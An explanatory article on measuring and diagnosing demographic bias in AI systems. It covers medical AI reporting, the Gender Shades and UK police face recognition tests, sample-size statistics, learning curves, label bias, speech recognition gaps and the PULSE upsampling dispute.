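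The evidence that the two scores identify real risks comes partly from an earlier version of the method. *Data AUDIT* (2023) planted artificial marks in medical images, trained hundreds of models and found that the method reliably picked out even nearly invisible marks that had biased the models. Natural shortcuts may be harder to find, since the tool can only score attributes that somebody recorded. If nobody noted which pictures contain rulers, G-AUDIT cannot flag rulers, although it may flag the clinic that uses them. Someone who knows the field also needs to interpret high scores. Age, for instance, is a risk factor for many cancers, so a program may be right to make some use of it.

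### What medical AI studies report about their patients

Buyers of a medical AI product usually can't inspect its data, so they depend on published studies. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products for reading medical scans. It checked whether the studies reported the number of patients by sex, age or race, and whether they broke down their results in the same way.

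| Published information | Studies | Share of 545 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient numbers by at least one of the three | 392 | 72% |
| Both patient numbers and results for the same groups | 77 | 14% |
| Patient numbers by race or ethnicity | 45 | 8% |
| Both numbers and results by race or ethnicity | 8 | 1.5% |

Most of the 392 studies gave only the split between men and women. Newer studies and those funded by the manufacturer were not significantly more likely to give results by group.

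If a study reports the number of patients in a group but not their results, it is still possible to estimate how badly a product could be serving that group. Walston and colleagues do this using the same reasoning as the limit on a group's error rate given earlier. In their data, Asian patients typically made up 14% of a test set. A product that detects 84% of disease overall misses 16%, so it could in theory miss every case among them. This estimate is approximate because Walston and colleagues use the group's share of all patients, whereas the calculation strictly requires its share of patients who have the disease. The estimate is impossible when a study gives no numbers for a group.

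Eye medicine has a similar record. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) checked 268 papers published in leading journals between June 2020 and June 2023. Sex was reported in 45.5% of them, and race, ethnicity or ancestry in 35.8%. Reporting of race, ethnicity or ancestry did not improve steadily. It was 46% in 2020, then 24%, 44% and 35% in the following years. Papers that reported race seldom explained where the information came from, and only seven of the 41 funded by the US National Institutes of Health did. Readers of the rest can't tell whether patients described themselves or a receptionist guessed.

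Official authorisation does not guarantee better reporting. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined the evidence behind AI devices that the FDA had authorised for Alzheimer's disease and related conditions. For 23 devices, information on patients' disease status, age, sex, race and ethnicity was incomplete, and no reason was given.

Datasets also commonly leave out entire countries. Most health datasets draw on patients from a few countries, as Alderman and colleagues note, and poorer health systems often lack the money and equipment to assemble their own data. A product tested only on such data may have a representation ratio of zero for countries where its maker hopes to sell it.

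### Why composition does not settle performance

Auditing a dataset's composition can show that a group is missing, but not how well a system works for that group. Asudeh and colleagues trained a simple program on the COMPAS records to predict who had offended before, and it was right about 76% of the time overall. When they removed all 100 Hispanic women from the training data and tested the program on 20 of them, it was right less than half the time. As they put the other 80 back in stages, accuracy for Hispanic women rose, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

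With only 20 people in the test, each person changes the result by five percentage points, so the support for filling gaps is weaker than it looks. The team also left two other small groups out of the training data, women and men whose race was recorded as "other". The program was right about 39% of the women and 59% of the men. Asudeh and colleagues think the men resembled the people still in the training data more closely than the women did. An audit that counted each group in the training data would not have shown this difference, because both counts would have been zero.

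## Designing a test set that shows differences between groups

Evaluation by group, also known as disaggregated evaluation, means counting a system's errors separately for each group. It requires a test set with enough cases from each. The best-known example is "Gender Shades", a 2018 study of programs that analyse faces, which introduced a new test set because the existing ones contained so few women with dark skin.

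### Gender Shades and the repeat audit

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each offered a program that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru tested all three in *Gender Shades* (2018). They first labelled the skin type of the people in two benchmarks, the public test sets researchers use to compare such programs. In IJB-A, which the US government had released as an unusually diverse collection, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, 86.2% had lighter skin. By an earlier estimate, a third benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One face recognition program had scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex.

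Builders of large face collections usually gathered images with software that finds faces in photographs, so any kind of face that the software tended to miss was scarce in the test set.

For their own set, Buolamwini and Gebru took official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Governments publish these portraits under permissive licences, and the pose and lighting vary little, so the faces should have been easy to classify. A dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type, and the researchers merged the six types into a lighter and a darker band. Each of the four combinations of sex and skin band made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

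These are the shares of each group that the programs got wrong:

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The older benchmarks would have hidden most of these differences. If each program kept its error rate for each group, the overall error on IJB-A's mix of people would be about 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM. Reporting results for darker-skinned women separately would not have helped much, because IJB-A has only 22 of them, and a 20% error rate on 22 people is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 40%.

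The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa's parliament, whose members have a wide range of skin types and consistent, high-resolution portraits. There, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, and the other two programs also did worst on darker-skinned women. Image quality was therefore not the main explanation. But the check can't separate skin colour from face shape or hairstyle, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that such features may have contributed.

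All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found that these misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This suggests that bad publicity pushed the first three companies to act, although nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before, so they may have been improving as well. The portraits were also available to download by then, and a company could have tuned its program to them, so only a new test set could show whether other women benefited as much.

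### False matches and missed matches

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which link two different people, but increases missed matches, which fail to link two photographs of the same person.

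The two errors often harm different people. In Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again. But a false match in a police search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results last updated in March 2025, reports false matches and missed matches separately for the algorithms that developers submit. To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This makes the test hard enough to be useful, since almost any program can tell a young Kenyan man from an elderly Polish woman. Each algorithm has one threshold, set so that three in every 100,000 comparisons overall are false matches. NIST lists the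 lowest and highest false match rates among combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. To measure missed matches, it compares good portraits with poorer photographs from airport immigration desks.

NIST finds that missed matches depend heavily on image quality. Poor light can underexpose dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can photograph a very tall person at an awkward angle. But false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy and warns about the continued use of old algorithms.

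### Police face search in Britain

British police forces were using one such algorithm, from the company Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make about 25,000 searches a month, comparing images from sources such as security cameras with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police had version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says that later versions greatly reduced bias.

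In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's test of the older version. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, which came in equal numbers from Asian, Black and white men and women. Some searches were for volunteers whose picture was in the database, so the laboratory could count missed matches. The rest were for volunteers whose picture was not there, so any result above the threshold was false.

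| Threshold | Missed, Asian | Missed, Black | Missed, white | False, Black women | False, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At the strictest threshold there were no false matches, but the algorithm missed matches for Black people most often. At 0.80, the groups had similar rates of missed matches but very different rates of false matches. Asian people also had a far higher false match rate than white people (4.0% against 0.04%). Among Black people, the false matches were almost entirely among women, and the rate for men was only 0.4%. Reporting only the overall rate for Black people (5.5%) would have hidden this difference between women and men.

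The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference between the false match rates for Black and white women grows from about 10 percentage points to 57, while the ratio shrinks from about 100 to 5. The ratio of 100 is also much less certain than the difference in points. White women account for roughly 800 of the searches, so their rate of 0.1% at the 0.80 threshold probably means a single false match, and one more would have halved the ratio.

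In this kind of search, a false match harms somebody in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for. The harm therefore depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same demographic make-up as recent arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results. White men accounted for 69% and would make up 29%. The real proportions would differ, because the police database does not hold equal numbers from each group.

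Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That drop does not show how many useful leads the police lost, since many of the missing matches may have been false. The Home Office would not disclose the current threshold. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem.

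The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that it made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on the algorithm's own scale. Differences between groups appeared above and below that range. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the algorithm missed 9.8% of matches for Black women and 1.7% for Asian men. The perfect score is encouraging, but the test was too easy to reveal differences at those settings. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often have blurred ones. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

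The laboratory's definition of "equitable" should also be treated with caution. An algorithm can qualify if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, yet the comparison across all six combinations of sex and ethnicity fell just short of significance. A small test set makes this criterion easier to pass. The American draft rules for oximeters are stricter because the maker must show that any difference is below a fixed limit.

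Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the laboratory found no significant differences between groups at two thresholds. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

In November 2026 police inspectors reported that the facial recognition algorithm used to search custody images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, adds that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match. Others had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The same month the government announced plans for a law on police use of the technology. Under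 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), an independent body would monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### How many cases each group needs

A measured error rate needs a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a system gets 5 of 100 cases wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If it gets 50 of 1,000 wrong, the interval runs from about 4% to 6.5%. Even when a system makes no errors, as a rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of cases. Microsoft's perfect score on lighter-skinned women in the South African parliament came from 27 people, so its true error rate for this group could have been as high as about 11%.

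Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The last column of the table shows how large a proportional test set must be to include *n* people from a group that makes up 4% of the population.

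| Error rates to tell apart | Cases per group | Proportional test set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 11,000 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 37,000 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 | 204,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,310 | 58,000 |

The proportional figures are somewhat pessimistic. When the other group is far larger, its error rate can be estimated almost exactly, so about 290 cases from the smaller group are enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one. A proportional test set would still need about 7,200 cases to include that many. A set with equal numbers from the two groups would need 860 cases in total.

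Only cases where the error could occur count towards these totals. To compare how often a program misses a disease, the builders need about 430 people with the disease in each group. If one patient in ten has it, they need about 4,300 patients per group.

The number of people in a test set matters as well as the number of images, as it does in an audit. The 60 Black women in the British test probably account for nearly 600 of the searches for absent people. If those searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false match rate would be about 1.2 points. The National Physical Laboratory reports 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give. Some faces resemble other people's much more than average, and taking more photographs of them does not change that.

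### Oversampling or borrowing strength

The most direct way to get enough cases is to oversample, which means including a larger share of people from small groups than the population has. The extra cases should come from the same places and cameras as everyone else's, or a difference in error may be due to the equipment. Buolamwini and Gebru had this problem because most of the darker-skinned faces in their test set came from different parliaments than the lighter-skinned ones.

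When more cases are too expensive or don't exist, a statistical model can borrow strength from other groups. It pulls each group's measured rate towards the average, and it pulls harder when the group is small:

estimate = *w* × (group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (average rate)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *v*)

Here *τ* is the typical spread of true error rates between groups, and *v* is the variance due to chance, which shrinks as the group gets more cases. Suppose the average error is 5%, *τ* is 3 percentage points, and a system gets 6 of a group's 40 cases wrong, a rate of 15%. Then *w* is about 0.43 and the estimate is 9.3%. If the system had got 60 of 400 wrong, *w* would be 0.88 and the estimate 13.8%.

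These estimates are closer to the truth on average across many groups, and they prevent false alarms about groups with only a few cases. But if the system performs exceptionally badly on a small group, the estimate will make its performance look better than it is, and finding such groups is often the reason for running the test.

A model can also use data from related groups, for example by estimating the error for darker-skinned women from the separate effects of sex and skin tone. *Gender Shades* shows that such estimates can be far too low. Face++ misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 6.0% of lighter-skinned women. Adding the two effects gives a predicted error of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but the actual error was 34.5%. For Microsoft, the predicted error would be 7.7%, but the actual error was 20.8%.

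Oversampling is therefore the better choice for any group or combination that the builders have reason to worry about. Models are more useful for the many remaining combinations, where they can help builders decide which to sample next. Builders who use a model should publish the raw counts beside its estimates.

### Comparisons that mislead

Even a large test set can show a difference that does not exist. If a system serves everybody equally well and its makers compare 20 separate groups with the average at the 5% significance level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to differ. They could require stronger evidence by dividing the significance level by 20, but each group would then need about 820 cases instead of 430 to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

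The worst-group error, the highest error rate of any group, tends to overstate the true rate for a similar reason. If each of 20 groups of 100 people has a true error rate of 5%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 9%. The makers should decide in advance which few comparisons matter most, and confirm any surprising result on new cases.

Groups may also differ in how difficult their cases are. Suppose a program errs on 2% of easy scans and 20% of hard ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 10% of one group's scans are hard and 40% of another's, their error rates will be 3.8% and 9.2%. Reporting easy and hard scans separately would show that the program is equally accurate for both groups at each level of difficulty. But the second group still experiences more errors, and if its scans are hard because the clinic's camera underexposes dark skin, adjusting for difficulty would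 hide that fault.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent the population well, because the data may reflect real differences between the groups' circumstances. If groups entered the dataset in different ways, comparing them may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how people were selected. For example, patients without insurance may get a scan only once a tumour is large. Because large tumours are easier to see, a program will find a larger share of these patients' tumours and seem to serve them better than insured patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they think causes the differences in the data, and control for them by weighting the data or comparing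 similar cases.

Some measures change with the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the condition. In this invented example, a program is equally good at recognising sick and healthy people in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 20% | 2% |
| Sick people it detects | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy people it clears | 95% | 95% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 92% | 95% |
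| Share of positive results that are right | 80% | 25% |

The program performs slightly better for group B on the measure in the fourth row, but far worse on the one in the fifth. The second and third rows are the fairest basis for comparing its performance between groups, because they do not depend on how common the disease is. But a patient with a positive result needs the figure in the fifth row, and doctors who treat every positive as certain would treat many healthy people in group B. A useful evaluation includes the base rate and all of these figures.

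Readers also need to check what a reported error rate measures. *Gender Shades* defines its error rate as the share of a program's positive answers that are wrong, a measure that would depend on the mix of men and women in the test set. Its figures are consistent only if the error rate is instead the share of each group that the program misclassified.

### FHIBE, a purpose-built image benchmark

In November 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) for testing many kinds of image software for bias. It contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries or areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Its makers obtained consent and paid participants instead of copying pictures from the web. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), a conversation with the project's leader, calls it the first public, globally diverse and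 consent-based dataset of its kind.

The participants described many of their own characteristics, so the labels depend less on an annotator's guess. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the set also covers different cameras and conditions, such as lighting and distance. An evaluator can therefore check whether an apparent difference between groups comes from how they were photographed.

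Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets. Nature Asia (2025) reports that FHIBE had more self-reported information, included a notable proportion of people whom other datasets underrepresent, and could reveal a wider variety of biases. For example, Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and linked this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A test set labelled only by sex would have shown this difference without helping to explain it.

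The researchers acknowledge that the set was difficult and expensive to make. It has about five images per person and, on average, fewer than 25 people per country. The set is large enough to compare two groups of several hundred people, but not to measure how well a program works in each country. A company that wanted a reliable error rate for Kenyan women would have to recruit several hundred of them itself.

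## Finding out why a group is served worse and whether more data would help

A test set can show that a system makes more mistakes for one group, but not how to fix them. The obvious response is to collect more cases from that group. This helps if the system has seen too few of them. It helps much less if the fault lies in the instrument, as with the oximeter's light, or in the outcomes that the system learned to predict. Someone who has confirmed that a gap is real can look for its cause with five tests:

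1. Train the system on growing samples and see whether the group's error is still falling.
2. If the error has levelled off, try a more flexible model on the same data.
3. If that doesn't help, look for measurements that are missing or poor for this group.
4. Check that the recorded outcomes mean the same thing for every group.
5. If the system has several components, test them separately.

Training on progressively larger samples is a good first test because it needs only data the builders already have. But the test relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, so the builders should check those too before paying for new cases.

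### Variance, bias and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a group's error into three parts. These can be understood by imagining the same type of model trained many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size.

- Variance is error due to the luck of the sample. When there are few cases, models trained on different samples give different answers about the same person.
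- Bias is the extra error in the answer that most of the models give, compared with the best possible answer. In this technical sense it has nothing to do with prejudice. It arises when a model is too simple for the group, such as a straight line that fits the majority well but misses a curve in the minority's data.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the measurements available.

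Suppose that 70% of the patients with a certain medical record survive. The best prediction for all of them is "survives", which is wrong for 30%. This error is noise, and only a further measurement could reduce it. If one in ten models predicts "dies", the average error rises to 34%, and the extra 4 points are due to variance. If every model predicts "dies" because it is too simple to distinguish these patients from sicker ones, the error is 70%, and the extra 40 points are due to bias.

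Write *N*, *B* and *V* for a group's average noise, bias and variance. The gap between two groups is then

gap = |(*N*₁ − *N*₂) + (*B*₁ − *B*₂) + (*V*₁ − *V*₂)|

For yes-or-no answers, *N* and *V* are weighted averages, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a model that disagrees with a wrong majority gives the best answer. The three differences can also cancel, because they can have opposite signs. Two groups may therefore have the same error rate even though one has too few cases and the other has poor measurements.

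More cases from the group reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and new or better measurements reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can give them equal error on average unless it gets further information or does worse than the best possible model. Some methods for making systems fairer accept worse performance and add errors for the group that was better off. Chen and colleagues consider this unethical in medicine when more data could have helped the other group.

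### Learning curves by group

A learning curve plots a system's error against the number of cases it trained on. To draw one for each group, the builders set aside a test set, train the system on 500 of a group's cases, then 1,000, then 2,000 and so on, and measure the group's error each time. They repeat each step with different random samples, since a single small one may be unusually good or bad. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 repetitions and found that the results fitted this formula well:

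error = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*

Here *n* is the number of the group's training cases. The first term is the part of the error that more data can remove, where *α* sets its size and *β* sets how fast it shrinks. The error that would remain with unlimited data is *δ*, which consists of bias and noise.

In this example with invented figures, a program that reads chest scans does badly for patients under 30 and for patients at a hospital with an old scanner. Its makers have 4,000 scans from each group, and they use the fitted curves to forecast each group's error with 16,000 scans.

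| Training scans from the group | Error, patients under 30 | Error, old scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| 2,000 | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| 4,000 | 10.2% | 14.7% |
| 16,000 (forecast) | 8.1% | 14.4% |

The figures assume that *β* is 0.5, so quadrupling the number of scans halves the part of the error that data can remove. The floor is 6% for the young patients and 14% for patients at the hospital with the old scanner. Another 12,000 scans from young patients would lower their error by about 2 points, while 12,000 more from the hospital would lower its patients' error by about a third of a point. Someone who looked only at today's error rates would collect the scans from the hospital, since its patients have the higher rate.

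The flat curve doesn't show whether the error comes from bias or noise. The makers should next train a more flexible model on the same scans. If the error falls, the old model was too simple. If it doesn't, they can ask radiologists to read the scans. If the radiologists do much better, the scans contain the necessary information and the program is failing to use it. If they also struggle, the scans probably lack the necessary detail, and the hospital needs a better scanner or a second test.

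Chen and colleagues tried their method on three real datasets, and the results differed. In the first, they used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Their model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. This gap in miss rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. But the fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in miss rates and about 8 in false positive rates.

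To find out where new measurements might help, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the gap between women and men was especially wide. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the rates were 54.3% and 46.1%. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing "manager" into narrower jobs could help more than adding people to the data.

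The second dataset, used to predict which patients would die in hospital, held notes on 25,879 intensive care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients, so a group's share of the data was a poor guide to how well the model served it. Some of the gaps between groups narrowed as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so they are a sensible group to check for missing measurements.

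The third task was to predict a book's rating from the text of a review. The model's squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The curves suggested that more reviews of books by women, the less represented group, might close the gap completely.

Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from ordinary amounts of data. A curve also forecasts only the value of adding cases like the existing ones. If all of a group's scans came from one clinic, a flat curve means that more scans from that clinic would add little, but scans from ten other clinics might help much more.

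### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Chen and colleagues' analysis does not cover errors in the recorded outcomes. If these errors differ between groups, a problem called label bias, every test described so far can give misleading results, because each one measures the system against the same faulty record.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and white patients who had received the same risk score from the algorithm. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

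The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was, and health systems spend less on Black patients partly because they have less access to care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half, and that correcting it would raise their share of that help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

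A perfectly representative sample would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to the cost of a patient who can easily see a doctor, and $1,400 to the cost of one who can't. A program offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is $8,000 or more. A patient with easy access qualifies with four conditions, but a patient with poor access needs six. Training the model on every patient in the country would teach it this difference in spending more precisely. Even if it predicted every patient's cost exactly, and an evaluation by group found no errors, patients with poor access would still need six conditions to qualify.

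Detecting label bias requires comparing the groups on a second measure of what the system is supposed to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with signs of illness. The second measure also needs checking, because a count of diagnoses, unlike a blood test given to everyone, would understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The remedy is to train the system on a better measure of the outcome, which may not require data from new patients.

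Label problems do not always hurt the group that suffered the discrimination. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses an economic model to study data that record outcomes only for people whom a biased decision-maker selected. For example, a lender who is prejudiced against a group might lend only to its most reliable members, judging them partly on impressions that never enter the records. Those borrowers would repay unusually well, so an algorithm trained on the loans would rate the whole group as a good risk. In the model, the more prejudiced the lender, the more the algorithm favours the group. The result is theoretical and depends on several assumptions, but it is a good reason to find out how outcomes entered a dataset before trying to correct them.

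### Finding the faulty component in speech recognition

Many systems are a chain of parts, and collecting data for the wrong part is a waste. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and other researchers at Stanford University traced a gap in speech recognition to one component. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with Black and white speakers from five American cities, matched by age and gender. They measured the word error rate:

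word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong and leaves one out, the error rate is 20%. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers (Stanford News, *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*). Black men had the highest error rates, and the gap was wider for people who used more African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

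The problem could have been in the acoustic model, which turns sounds into likely words, or in the language model, which estimates how plausible a sequence of words is. A language model trained on standard English might rate a sentence such as "He a pastor", which leaves out "is", as implausible. The researchers tested for this using perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a phrase. According to University of Washington slides summarising the result, perplexity was lower for African American English than for general American English, so its grammar was not what made it hard to transcribe.

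The researchers also compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. A language model has the same text to score in both cases, so any remaining gap must come from the sound. The gap was as large as before, which pointed to the acoustic models, although differences in microphones or rooms could also have contributed. More text written in African American English would probably have helped little, but recordings of more Black speakers might help. The researchers recommended collecting such recordings, though they had not trained a system on increasing amounts of audio and so could not say how many hours would close the gap.

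The error rates describe the systems as they were in 2020. Many newer systems use a single network for sound and language, so they have no separate acoustic model to examine. The identical-phrase test still works on them because it requires only recordings and transcripts.

### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020 two prominent AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether the fault in such systems lies in the data. They were discussing PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Given a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, it had produced an image of a white man.

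Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because its developers had used a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that exactly the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She told him to listen to scholars from marginalised communities who had studied the subject. In a talk quoted by Last Week in AI, she said that fairness is also about society, and that engineers cannot shy away from that.

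The Gradient reproduces much of the exchange. LeCun answered that he had never meant that data was the only cause, and listed others, including a model's architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. But he maintained that data had become the main source of bias, because modern networks learn from raw images instead of features that engineers design by hand. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training. Other researchers objected that showing categories equally often is itself a choice about the algorithm. Gebru ended the conversation, and several people criticised LeCun for lecturing an expert on her own subject and telling her not to be emotional.

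PULSE is a good test of the narrower question. The program searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. Many different faces match. *PULSE* (2020), the paper that introduced the program, gained a section on possible causes after the Obama picture spread. Neither changing the region searched nor starting from many random points made an apparent difference. The paper attributes the problem mostly to StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white. This supports LeCun's explanation, though the imbalance reached PULSE through a component that its developers chose.

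Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, ran an experiment close to the one LeCun had described. They trained five face-sharpening methods on a set of faces that was more than 80% white, and again on a set with roughly equal numbers from seven racial categories. They tested each on 1,400 faces, 200 per category, and counted how often the sharpened face appeared to belong to a different category from the original.

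| Method | Wrong category, mostly white training data | Wrong category, balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adjusted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

Balanced data nearly halved the error of DDRM but hardly changed that of PULSE, the program that LeCun was discussing. With the mostly white data, the error ranged from 33% to 68% depending on the method. The benefit of balance may be smaller than the table suggests, because the balanced set was also larger, with about 87,000 pictures compared with about 20,000. A program classified the faces by race, and it is right only about 71% of the time on such faces, although Laszkiewicz and colleagues kept only test pictures that it had classified correctly before blurring.

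A simpler experiment with cats and dogs explains how a method can make an imbalance worse. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, consider a blurred picture from a population of 80% dogs and 20% cats. Suppose that it looks twice as likely to have come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it shows a dog is still

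0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always picks the more likely animal will therefore draw a dog. If no blurred picture favours a cat more strongly than this one does, the program will draw only dogs, even though dogs make up only 80% of the data. Posterior Sampling instead picks an answer at random according to its probability, so it would draw a cat from this picture one time in three.

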